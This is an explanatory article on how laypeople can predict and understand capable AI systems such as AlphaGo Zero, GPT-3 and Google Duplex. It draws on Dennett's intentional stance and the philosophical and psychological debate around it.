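# How laypeople can understand highly capable AI systems: AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3, Google Duplex and their successors

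## Three systems and the people who use them

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems match or exceed people at a task but work in ways their users cannot follow. Laypeople, who use or encounter such a system without training in how engineers build it, still have to decide what to expect from it, how to interpret its answers and how far to trust them. How they can do this is a question for computer science, psychology and philosophy, and the proposed answers differ considerably. One proposal is that laypeople can cope only by treating the machine as if it had intentions. Others rely more on explanations, or on designing systems whose behaviour people can anticipate.

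AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and Google Duplex appeared between 2017 and 2020, and each is hard to understand for a different reason. AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go better than any person. GPT-3 writes fluent text on almost any subject, and Duplex phones businesses in a voice that passes for human. Newer systems have since overtaken all three, but the same difficulties remain.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board. The game involves no chance, and only winning counts. DeepMind, an AI company that Google acquired in 2014, built several Go programs whose names are easy to confuse. AlphaGo Fan defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee, the program most people mean by "AlphaGo", beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best professionals, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master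 won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), earlier versions first trained on thousands of games between people, whereas Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero has two parts, which *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes in full. One is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in the arrangement of the stones and the recent history of the game, and it outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The other part is a tree search, which explores possible continuations before the program chooses a move.

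In each simulation, the program steps forward from the current position, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions already explored beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network initially gave the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early, but the bonus shrinks each time it tries a move, so after a while it keeps choosing only moves that have led to good positions. When the simulation reaches an unexplored position, the network evaluates it once, and that evaluation goes into the averages for every move that led there. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, in about 0.4 seconds, and then favoured the moves it had tried most often.

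All of the learning came from self-play, training in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. Each position in a finished game supplied two targets for the network: the move probabilities π that the search had arrived at, and the eventual winner z, scored as +1 or −1. The training procedure then adjusted the parameters θ to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

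where p stands for the network's own move probabilities and v for its forecast of the winner. The first term penalises bad forecasts, the middle one pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters from growing too large. This works because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone. The network is always learning from a player somewhat better than itself, and whatever it learns makes the next round of searching stronger.

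After AlphaGo Zero had trained for 72 hours, playing 4.9 million games against itself, Silver and colleagues matched it against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the time limits of the original match. Zero won 100 games to 0. A second instance, with a larger network and 40 days of training, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Much of that strength comes from looking ahead. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, but its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. On the Elo scale, a gap of 200 points means the stronger side wins about three games in four.

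In the same work, the team trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training, which showed that stronger play need not be more humanlike. AlphaGo Zero also learned some skills in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early on about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training. It discovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations.

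*第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that anyone can now use strong Go programs and that professionals study with them for hours every day. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played the open-source program KataGo with a two-stone head start and lost the first game. He then won the series two games to one, according to 台灣大紀元's *圍棋第一人 申真諝2：1擊退AI* (2026), but the head start shows how much stronger the program is.

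### GPT-3

GPT-3, which the company OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a large language model, a neural network that learns to continue text and that people can then use for many tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any comparable earlier model, and that it was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from web pages. A token is a fragment of text, on average about 0.7 of a word. Given a passage, GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

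This procedure includes no step specific to translation, grammar or arithmetic. The user sets the task by writing examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues. To have sentences corrected, for instance, the user writes a faulty sentence, its correction and another faulty sentence, and leaves the next correction blank. The examples make a correction the most likely continuation without changing the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues tried this with invented words. They defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence about one that an uncle had given as a gift. For "screeg", defined as to swing a sword at something, it used the past tense "screeghed". It also corrected a batch of bad English sentences, though in one about renting a house cheap it dropped "cheap" and so changed the meaning.

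With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit additions and a tenth of five-digit ones. A person who can add three-digit numbers can use the same method on longer ones. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so it had probably not just memorised the answers. Its mistakes often looked like a failure to carry a 1, which suggests some sort of calculation, but they did not know what sort. They wrote that the model's decisions are "not easily interpretable", and they could not say whether it learns a new task from the examples or recognises one that it met in training.

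The products of 2026 differ greatly from this bare predictor. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how developers train a model further on sample instructions and human ratings, then add software that supplies standing instructions, retrieves documents and runs tools. The model still predicts one token at a time, but the results of one action feed into the next, so the system as a whole can work through a task.

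### Google Duplex

In May 2018, Google announced Duplex, a system that phoned businesses on a user's behalf to book a restaurant table or a haircut, or to ask about holiday opening hours. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), the developers' own account, says that they confined the system to "closed domains", areas narrow enough to explore extensively, and that it could not hold a general conversation.

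During a Duplex call, speech recognition software turned the other person's words into text. This text went to a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step while carrying information forward. The network combined the text with features of the sound, the conversation so far and the details of the errand to produce a written reply, which speech synthesis software read aloud. Context mattered because "OK for 4" can mean four people or four o'clock. Google had trained the network on anonymised phone conversations. If an appointment was unusually complex, Duplex signalled to a human operator, who could finish the job.

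Duplex sounded human partly because its developers deliberately added hesitations and adjusted its timing. It said "hmm" and "uh" where the synthesiser joined very different units of sound, or where the system needed more time to process. People expect an instant answer to "hello?", so in extreme cases Duplex bypassed its main network and used a faster, cruder approximation, usually with a more hesitant reply. After a very complex sentence, it added a delay, which made the conversation feel more natural. The demonstration recordings impressed many listeners and disturbed others, because the people answering the phone seemed not to know that they were talking to a machine.

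Google announced on 20 November 2026 that Duplex's abilities were now part of Tasks in Gemini, its AI assistant. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* that the old system needed a separate dialogue model for each kind of call, while the new one runs on Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 models, accepts errands in the user's own words and identifies itself as automated. Lilly (2026) describes in *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* an experimental feature for Pixel 11 phones that gets through phone menus and waits on hold.

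### Why each system is hard to understand

When AlphaGo Zero makes an odd move, an amateur cannot tell whether it is a blunder or an insight, and often a professional cannot either, because the program plays better than they do. Knowing how good human players think helps less than one would expect, since in DeepMind's own comparison, similarity to human play was a poor guide to strength. Every game of Go ends with an undisputed winner, so an observer can learn that the program is stronger without understanding any of its moves. Many tasks for which people might want a superhuman adviser have no such clear result.

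GPT-3 is hard to understand because, unlike a Go program, it has no fixed range of tasks. Nobody could have listed in advance what it would be able to do, and its developers found out by testing it, including on tasks they made up for the purpose. A user has to generalise from a handful of attempts, and the results are misleading. GPT-3 beat the average college applicant on analogy questions from an American entrance exam, yet it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. It solved about 40% of one kind of anagram but almost never managed to spell a word backwards. It can even be unclear which task GPT-3 is doing. When Brown and colleagues gave it the opening sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and added replies and follow-ups. Putting three complete news articles at the start of the prompt fixed this, but a user would have to know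 that, since no error message appears.

Before people can try to understand Duplex, they have to recognise that it is a machine, and they may not. A restaurant employee who takes the caller for a person relies on experience of people, which mostly works well enough for booking a table but can mislead. An "uh" from a person suggests doubt or a search for words. Duplex sometimes said "uh" when its processing was cruder and less confident, so the usual reading was roughly right, but at other times the "uh" only covered a join between two units of sound. The user who ordered the call knows that a machine is making it and can stay out of it entirely. The employee who answers the phone may not know this and did not choose to deal with a machine.

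A single system can present more than one of these difficulties. Brown and colleagues gave groups of about 80 Americans short news articles, some written by people and some by language models, and asked which were which. Readers judged GPT-3's articles correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a deliberately bad model, the figure was 86%. The Gemini calls of 2026 likewise use a synthetic voice for an open-ended list of errands, although the business is told that the caller is a machine.

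### Four tests of understanding

To say that someone "understands" a system can mean several things, and it saves confusion to separate them. Four abilities matter most for a layperson:

1. Predicting the next output: given an input, the person can say what the system will do.
2. Answering what-if questions: the person can say how the output would change if part of the input were different.
3. Saying why an output occurred, and why some other output did not.
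4. Knowing when to rely on the system, and when to check its output or ignore it.

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) discuss the suggestion that a system is intelligible if a person can easily predict its output, but they prefer to ask whether the person can answer what-if questions about how the output would change if the input did. Anyone who can predict the output for every input can also answer these questions, by predicting twice and comparing. But a person can sometimes answer them without being able to predict the output. Take a program that rates a passage as positive or negative by combining weights for thousands of words. Nobody could do the sum in their head, but a user who looks up the weight of a single word can tell which way the rating would move if that word were missing. What-if questions are therefore the easier test, and often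 the more useful one for people who want to know what they could do differently.

"Why" questions usually imply a comparison. Suppose an image recognition program labels a picture as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, and someone asks why. If the person expected a different bird, pointing to the colour is a good answer. If they wondered why the program did not label it as a pair of denim trousers, the colour does not help, and the answer should mention the wings and beak. Weld concludes that the ideal explanation differs from one person to the next, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give every user the same one.

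Users can rely on a system too much and accept wrong outputs (overreliance), or too little and reject correct ones (underreliance). They cannot work out which outputs to trust from a good average score, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people do and still make some that no person would. Weld retells the case of a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death and had learned to treat a history of asthma as lowering that risk. This was probably because asthma patients got prompt and aggressive treatment, and so died less often. The model was highly accurate on its test data, but its estimate would have been dangerously low for an asthmatic who had not yet had that treatment.

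Even with an ordinary household machine, a person can pass some of these tests and fail others. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody needs to know the thermodynamics of a refrigerator to use its controls. Most owners can predict that turning the dial towards cold will make the milk colder tomorrow, but many cannot explain why the lettuce at the back froze when the milk in the door did not. They also know when to rely on the refrigerator only some of the time. They rightly trust it every day, but after a six-hour power cut they are unsure whether the chicken is still safe to eat.

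People understand a calculator in a different way. Hardly anyone can predict what it will show for 4,817 × 2,963, but people know when to rely on it (nearly always, barring a mistyped digit). They can also answer many what-if questions, such as what happens to the product if one of the numbers doubles. Even so, a calculator can mislead them. For 2 + 3 × 4, a cheap pocket calculator may well show 20, while a scientific one shows 14, because the cheap model completes each operation as it is entered. People who know this can explain the 20, but others may decide that the machine is broken or, worse, believe the answer.

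Much as in the calculator case, an amateur facing AlphaGo Zero cannot predict the moves but can be justifiably confident about who will win. With GPT-3, by contrast, a user could safely predict that a news article would be fluent, but this didn't show whether the article could be relied on, because the model had no access to the events behind the headline it was continuing.

### Mental models, folk theories and machinery

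A mental model is a person's inner picture of a system, used to predict what the system will do. It must let the person imagine a different input and get a usable answer, but Popowski and colleagues stress that it need not describe the system's insides. A mental model is also specific to a purpose. A cook's model of a refrigerator can be correct and good enough for keeping milk cold, yet useless to a repairer.

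Folk theories are looser, incomplete beliefs about how a system works, formed from experience and hearsay. They can include matters that have little to do with inputs and outputs, such as the motives of the company behind the system. Popowski and colleagues describe people as falling back on folk theories when a system seems too complex for anything more structured. A folk theory can still be partly true and support decent guesses. Laypeople are not the only ones who hold them. Lin applies the term to slogans that researchers, journalists and policymakers repeat about language models, from "just autocomplete" to "proto-agents", and argues that each exaggerates a real feature of the technology into an account of the whole.

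The description "just autocomplete" has become less useful as the systems have changed. It fit GPT-3 fairly well. A person who held this view might have foreseen that GPT-3 could continue a lone opening sentence as a string of tweets, and might have guessed how to prevent it. The same person would be poorly prepared for a 2026 assistant that looks up documents, runs a tool and acts on the results, even though the assistant is still built around a next-token predictor. The slogan describes how developers train the underlying model, but users need to anticipate how the finished product will behave.

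People can understand how a system behaves without understanding its machinery, and vice versa. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a large language model that sorts social media posts into political and non-political ones. Most people could predict its classifications quite well, despite its hundreds of billions of parameters, because they can apply the same concept of politics themselves. Conversely, a model that only adds up weighted inputs can be more opaque than a deep neural network if the inputs are convoluted enough.

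AlphaGo is the clearest case of a system whose machinery is understood but whose behaviour is baffling. One of the engineers behind the 2016 version called it "a very, very simple program", and Dean, who teaches the program's workings to students at Cornell University, basically agrees in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026). Lee Sedol had also assumed that it just calculated probabilities, until a move in the second game persuaded him that it was creative. The engineer was describing the machinery and Lee the behaviour, so they need not have disagreed. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply to that move, and learning the program's equations probably would not have helped him reply faster.

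## The argument for treating machines as if they had intentions

Lee Sedol could not have used AlphaGo's equations to choose his next move, but he could ask what the program was trying to achieve, as most people naturally would. Guglielmo Papagni and Sabine Koeszegi argued in 2021 that in everyday social life, laypeople can understand and predict complex artificial agents only by treating them as if they had intentions. Their examples include AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and Google Duplex. The idea goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the much weaker chess computers of his day.

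### Dennett's three stances

Suppose someone playing against a chess computer wants to predict its next move. Dennett describes three ways to do this, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, the player uses the computer's physical state and the laws of nature to predict what it will do. One could in principle trace the electrical energy from the pressed keys through the circuits to the printed reply, but there are too many variables for anyone to do this in practice. People reserve the physical stance for simple cases and breakdowns, such as when they say a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

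From the design stance, the player predicts that the computer will do what its makers built it to do. Someone who knew the program exactly could work out the move by following its instructions, regardless of the hardware. People make such predictions every day. A typist in 1971 expected a bell to ring when the typewriter carriage neared the margin, without needing to know how the mechanism worked.

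A player who takes the intentional stance ascribes goals and information to the computer and predicts that it will do what is most rational given both. The goal is checkmate and the information includes the rules and the position of the pieces, so the player predicts that the computer will make the best move. Dennett's prediction might also depend on whether the computer had information about his inability to see four moves ahead.

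The easier stances rest on stronger assumptions. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine malfunctions. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, but it also fails if the machine works properly and its designers simply built a poor chess player. Dennett thought the intentional stance was worth this added risk of error, because the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. People can also switch stances as needed. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

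Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, so a computer need not have a mind to be one. People do the same calculation and get the same prediction whether they call what they ascribe "beliefs" or "belief-analogues".

### From chess opponents to laypeople

Papagni and Koeszegi extend this from chess opponents to everyone who meets an artificial agent. Their reasoning comes down to five steps:

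1. Laypeople have to predict and make sense of the artificial agents they meet in daily life.
2. They cannot do this from the physical or the design stance, because the systems are too complex and the mathematics too demanding.
3. Ascribing goals and beliefs to a system gives them predictions they can use.
4. They can do so without claiming that the system has a mind.
5. Ascribing intentions is therefore the only viable strategy for non-experts.

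In the fourth step, Papagni and Koeszegi use "seemingly intentional behaviour" to mean machine behaviour that looks goal-directed, without making any claim about what lies behind it. They limit their conclusion to tasks that call for social thinking, and they require that people know beforehand that they are dealing with a machine. For a robotic vacuum cleaner or lawnmower, they recommend explaining the machine mechanically, especially when it breaks down.

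The first step of the argument lumps together different needs. A restaurant employee on the phone with Duplex has to anticipate its next question, whereas someone refused a bank loan wants to know whether the refusal was fair. Ascribing intentions to the system might help the employee but do little for the loan applicant.

### How much of the design a layperson can use

An invented case in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) strongly supports the claim that laypeople cannot understand the design of these systems. Lucie applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550 out of 1,000, and the bank turns her down. When she asks why, the bank shows her a diagram of the network, with 10 layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections. It explains that the programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores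 came close to those of human assessors. It even lets her watch her own data, a list of about 100,000 numbers, pass through the layers.

Lucie points to the number 13,483, which a neuron in the middle has just output, and asks what it shows about her. The bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself. Even with the entire design in front of her, she still can't tell whether she didn't get the loan because of her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the French film fans she follows on Twitter.

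Full technical disclosure can evidently leave a layperson with no basis for prediction. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that laypeople can make no useful design-stance predictions, and Dennett's own examples count against that. One is "Strike the match and it will light", a prediction anyone can make without knowing any chemistry. He also points out that a computer has designs at several levels of abstraction, from transistors and switches up to parts that generate strategies and test their consequences. Papagni and Koeszegi make the design stance look harder than it is when, in discussing AlphaGo, they more or less equate it with the mathematics.

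Someone who believes that a social media feed sorts posts by likes has a complete, if crude, theory of the feed's design. The theory may be false, but it yields predictions the person can check: posts with more likes will appear higher up, and a post that lost its likes would sink. The theory does not mention anything the feed wants or believes.

In *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, Larghi and Datteri (2023) describe another alternative. John asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and gets Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". He might suppose that the speaker believed he wanted Dylan. Or he might picture a chain of parts, in which a microphone records his voice, one component turns the recording into text and another searches for the song. He would then conclude that something went wrong at one of these steps. This second explanation is more useful to him, because if he can find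 out what text the speaker produced, he will know whether to speak more clearly or to blame the search.

Larghi and Datteri think John's picture differs from the design stance because it includes representations, inner states that are about something (here, a song), and Dennett reserves that kind of "aboutness" for the intentional stance. They admit that the distinction needs more work, but it hardly matters here, since on either description John explains the speaker's behaviour without attributing beliefs or desires to it. A bigger weakness is that they have no experimental evidence that laypeople think this way. They observe only that words such as "data" and "memory" have entered ordinary speech, and that it would not be surprising if people used them to picture AI systems.

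Whether a layperson can use the design stance therefore depends on whether somebody can give a short, roughly true description of the system. Such a description probably exists for some feeds. For a Go program, "it searches for the move most likely to win" is short and true, but no amateur could use it to predict the next move. The intentional stance ought to help in cases like this.

### Move 37 and the limits of prediction

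AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee kept him thinking for more than 12 minutes. Human players would hardly ever have played it in that position, and commentators wondered whether the program had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and move 37 became famous for its brilliance.

Papagni and Koeszegi use the episode to support their argument. They borrow the psychologist Fritz Heider's idea that people recognise intentional action by seeing different means lead to the same end. AlphaGo's moves were often surprising, but all of them served to win the game. They think a layperson has a better chance of learning from a strange move by treating it as the choice of a player who wants to win than by starting from the mathematics. They concede that the audience saw this purpose in move 37 only in hindsight, and that some people had first attributed the move to a system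 error.

The concession weakens their argument more than they admit. When AlphaGo made the move, viewers could think either that it was good for reasons they could not see or that it was a blunder. Assuming that AlphaGo was playing rationally favoured the first explanation, but viewers doubted that very assumption. Later play settled the matter, and it would have done so equally well for someone who thought of AlphaGo as a calculating device. Even afterwards, "it played there because it wanted to win" explains very little. The same can be said of every other move in the match, including those in the one game AlphaGo lost, so it does not tell a viewer why the program played there and not somewhere else.

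Dennett knew that such predictions were "precarious", partly because a person may be worse than the computer at finding the best move. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, is more optimistic about chess. He says a player can rank the 20 or 30 available moves from wisest to least wise, and then expect the computer to choose one of the top four. This narrows the possibilities a great deal, but ranking the moves takes skill at chess, which most laypeople don't have. Go is harder still, because a full-size board has 361 points, and at move 37 more than 300 of them were still empty. The professionals who suspected that move was a mistake could certainly rank Go moves, but this doesn't seem to have helped them here.

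Anyone who could foresee every move of a Go program could play those moves themselves, and would then be as strong as the program. A weaker player must therefore fail to foresee at least some of its moves, however well they understand its goals, but can still be almost certain that it will win. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a program gets stronger, people have more reason to be confident of the result, but its individual moves may become harder to guess.

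The claim that ascribing goals gives laypeople usable predictions faces a difficulty in the case of AlphaGo Zero. Laypeople who take the intentional stance can correctly predict who will win, but they could do so more easily from the program's record or from the design-stance description "DeepMind built this program to win at Go." The intentional stance is the natural one to take for predicting the next move, but laypeople can't work out what a rational player would do.

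Some useful predictions lie in between. An amateur who threatens a large group of stones can expect the program either to save it or to take something at least as valuable elsewhere. When the program plays a quiet move near a group that looked safe, the amateur has reason to check whether it really is. A player needs only a modest knowledge of Go to reason like this, and the equations would be little help. Dennett originally claimed only that a person who treats the machine like an intelligent opponent may be able to avoid defeat.

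Even these predictions depend on ascribing the right goal. A human player who is far ahead often seems to want to win by as much as possible. For AlphaGo, a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by fifty. Someone who assumes that the program wants a big win will be puzzled when it gives away points in a game it is winning, and may mistake sound play for weakness.

### Mistakes that no person would make

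Predictions from the intentional stance assume that the system acts rationally, but people often don't. Dennett held that when an intentional prediction about someone fails, we first look for something they didn't know or an unexpected goal, and only then question their rationality. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought this plainly wrong. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011, reprinted from the early 1980s), he imagines a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

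Stich's explanation is that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal of perfect reason. We know what it is like to get a sum wrong, so we can easily describe the boy as wanting to give the right change and failing. We find it harder to make sense of mistakes that we can't imagine making. Stich gives the example of Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He says he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this. People would look for a hidden motive, and if they found none, they would no longer be able to make sense of Otto.

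Papagni and Koeszegi reply that machines differ from people in this respect. Engineers do not usually give machines the option of behaving irrationally, so apparent irrationality is probably due to an error or malfunction, and the user should switch to a mechanical view. Sometimes, though, the machine had a good reason that the user missed, and the user needs an explanation. This reply is adequate for a stuck vacuum cleaner, and the point about missed reasons fits move 37.

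It doesn't fit GPT-3, which could usually add three-digit numbers but rarely five-digit ones. GPT-3 hadn't malfunctioned, and there was no hidden good reason for its errors. These mistakes are like Otto's, because a person who can add three-digit numbers can nearly always add five-digit ones. GPT-3 also gave no signal that it was time to change stance, since it wrote wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

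Defenders of the intentional stance have applied it to later language models. A 2024 forum post, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, proposes that a model's "beliefs" come from its training text and its "goal" from the task the user sets, and argues that people who work with these models can't in practice do without such terms. One commenter objected that the models still had "shocking gaps" in understanding, where predictions based on beliefs and goals fail. Models have improved a good deal since then, which weakens the objection, but their mistakes, though rarer, can still be just as strange.

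A different comment on the post raises a more lasting problem. People say that a thermostat "wants" to keep the room at a certain temperature, but nobody expects it to make long-term plans. In effect, people have one intentional stance for thermostats and another for human beings, each with its own expectations, and they would have to learn a further one for language models. If that is right, much of their ability to predict a system comes from experience with that kind of system. Everyday psychology gives them a starting point that they then have to correct.

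In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby (2023) argue that the intentional stance credits machines with too much and the design stance with too little. They propose instead that a person acting together with a machine should treat it as fully rational in choosing means, but unable to choose or reconsider its ends. The person should expect this rationality only in the domain its designers built it for. One of their motives is moral, since they think it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down during an important task.

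The proposal describes AlphaGo and Duplex well. AlphaGo will look for the best way to win, but it will never let a child win out of kindness. Duplex could negotiate a different time for a haircut, but would not have considered whether the user needed one. The proposal works less well for general-purpose language models, because users can't see where the domain ends. "Fully rational about means" also poorly describes a system that can add short numbers but not long ones. Strasser and Wilby thought that machines able to weigh their own ends were unlikely to appear soon, if ever, but that forecast looks much less reliable in 2026.

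### Whether it matters that the intentions are not real

John Searle, another American philosopher, regarded mental states as biological phenomena, like growth and digestion. If he is right, a computer has no genuine intentions, and it might seem a mistake to ascribe any to it. Papagni and Koeszegi answer that ascribing intentions is a strategy people use, and that its usefulness does not depend on the machine's inner workings. Strasser and Wilby question Searle's premise, since there may be ways of being an agent other than that of living things.

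Ned Block objects that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible turn in a conversation of limited length and looks up the right one. It would talk as well as a person, but in Block's view all the intelligence would belong to the programmers who had written the replies. Papagni and Koeszegi largely accept this. They criticise Dennett for tying having a mind so closely to behaviour, and keep only his claim that the intentional stance is useful. The stance would be useful even with Block's machine, since anyone who asked it a sensible question could expect a sensible answer.

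Internal differences can still make predictions wrong. Stich recalls Dennett's two imaginary robots, Ruth and Sally, both built to act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's inner processes closely copy Mary's, whereas Sally produces the same actions with a quite different program. From the intentional stance the three are indistinguishable, because the same beliefs and desires predict what each will do. But Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's, so someone who knows Mary well would predict Sally's ordinary actions correctly and could be quite wrong about when she will make mistakes. Duplex was a little like Sally, since its "uh" did not always mean what a person's would.

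A user deciding when to rely on a system most needs to know about its errors. The intentional stance can mislead users about those errors even if, as Papagni and Koeszegi say, people can adopt it without believing that machines really have intentions.

Marc Slors argues that Dennett's reasoning is circular because Dennett never explains what it is to adopt the intentional stance without mentioning intentions. Papagni and Koeszegi respond that they are describing what goes on in the user's mind and need not assume anything about the machine's. This reply seems good enough for machines, since the people who take the stance already have real beliefs, though a theory that tried to explain all minds this way might be circular.

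Dennett points out a related circle, which causes more trouble in practice. If a man is standing under a tree, we can infer that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, but inferring what he wants requires assumptions about what he believes. For animals, Dennett breaks the circle by assuming that they want what they need to survive. For a Go program, the rules of the game provide a starting point because they define winning. We have no such starting point for GPT-3. When it continued the opening sentence of a news story as a series of tweets, a user could say that it was trying to write an article and did it badly, or that it was trying to write tweets and did it well. Both explanations fit the output, but they suggest different changes to the prompt.

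### When reasons are explanation enough

Lucie wanted to know whether the bank had treated her fairly, not to predict SmartCredit's next score. Zerilli thinks an explanation in terms of reasons is often enough to judge fairness. He draws a comparison with a town council that bans tall buildings. Residents want to hear the two or three considerations that decided the vote, not see scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a decision from a person, we should normally expect the same kind of explanation.

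He requires the explanation to be brief enough to grasp and to let people predict, much better than by chance, what the system would do with other inputs. Prediction tests the explanation, because if the stated reasons really produced the decision, they should lead to the same result again.

One of Zerilli's examples is an image classifier that had to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and researchers were able to show that the classifier was going by the snow. Put as a reason, this becomes "there is snow in the picture, so the animal is a wolf". Anyone can see that it is a bad reason, and needs to know nothing about the network's parameters to reject the decision. Zerilli also mentions a tool that American authorities use to estimate whether offenders will commit another crime. It takes in 137 variables, but researchers could predict its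 results from two of them, the offender's age and number of previous convictions. (As far as anyone knows, this tool is not a neural network.)

These examples strongly support short explanations, but they give less support to the idea that the explanations must mention beliefs and desires. "It goes by age and previous convictions" works just as well as "it believes that young people with many convictions are likely to reoffend". Zerilli grants that the goals of such systems are rather trivial, since a risk tool's only goal is to assign risk scores. He also accepts that an explanation that left out beliefs and goals would be no worse if it were as brief and predicted as well. On his account, ascribing intentions is one good way for laypeople to assess a decision, but Papagni and Koeszegi's conclusion requires it to be the only good way.

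People can also be given a perfectly clear reason for a decision and still be unable to judge it. Anyone could have stated the pneumonia model's reason for rating asthma patients as low-risk, but only someone who knew how hospitals treated them could see what was wrong with it. Zerilli warns that a system may also find a counterintuitive correlation that no existing knowledge can explain. Even an expert with a full account of the system might then be unable to say whether to follow its recommendation. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to reject the finding just because it looks odd.

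## What happens when people judge machines by human standards

Laypeople often treat machines as if they had intentions, whether or not they need to, and they do this even with things far simpler than AlphaGo. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied what prompts this habit, but researchers have only recently begun to test with large numbers of ordinary users whether it helps people predict what a machine will do.

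### What prompts people to ascribe intentions

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened, and only one gave a mainly geometrical description. The rest wrote about living beings that chased and fought each other.

Movement alone can therefore be enough to make something seem intentional, but it has to make some sense. Peter Pantelis and colleagues (2014, 2016) had people watch simple shapes that moved on their own in a two-dimensional virtual world. Viewers tended to agree, correctly, on whether a shape was attacking another or fleeing from it, and they judged more accurately when the shapes had adapted to their surroundings. Dan Pinchbeck (2008) described a video game in which senseless behavior made characters seem less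 intentional. Human mercenaries hunted the player on land but relaxed as soon as they were in water, where they were easy targets. Mutant monkeys stayed out of the water, where they would have drowned, and seemed more intentional than the mercenaries.

Several research groups have scanned people's brains during games of rock-paper-scissors to find out whether they think about a machine opponent as they do about a human one. In *How do we think machines think?*, Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues (2012) told 18 male students that they would play against a computer that chose at random, a small humanoid robot with an artificial intelligence that learned from earlier games, and one of the researchers. The researchers had in fact scripted every game, with the same wins and losses against each opponent, so only the players' beliefs about their opponents differed. The medial prefrontal cortex and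 the right temporoparietal junction, which usually become active when people think about other people's thoughts, responded only to the human. Regions involved in attention and working memory also responded to the robot, but less than to the human.

Chaminade and colleagues took this as a sign that people have no settled way of thinking about an artificial opponent. Sam Thellman and colleagues (2017) instead attributed the result to the game. They argued that rock-paper-scissors leaves little room for strategy, so players had little reason to think about the robot's intentions, and that the same robot might have seemed intentional at chess or Go. But players did think about the human opponent's mind in the same game, which Thellman's interpretation can explain only if people think about other people's minds by default.

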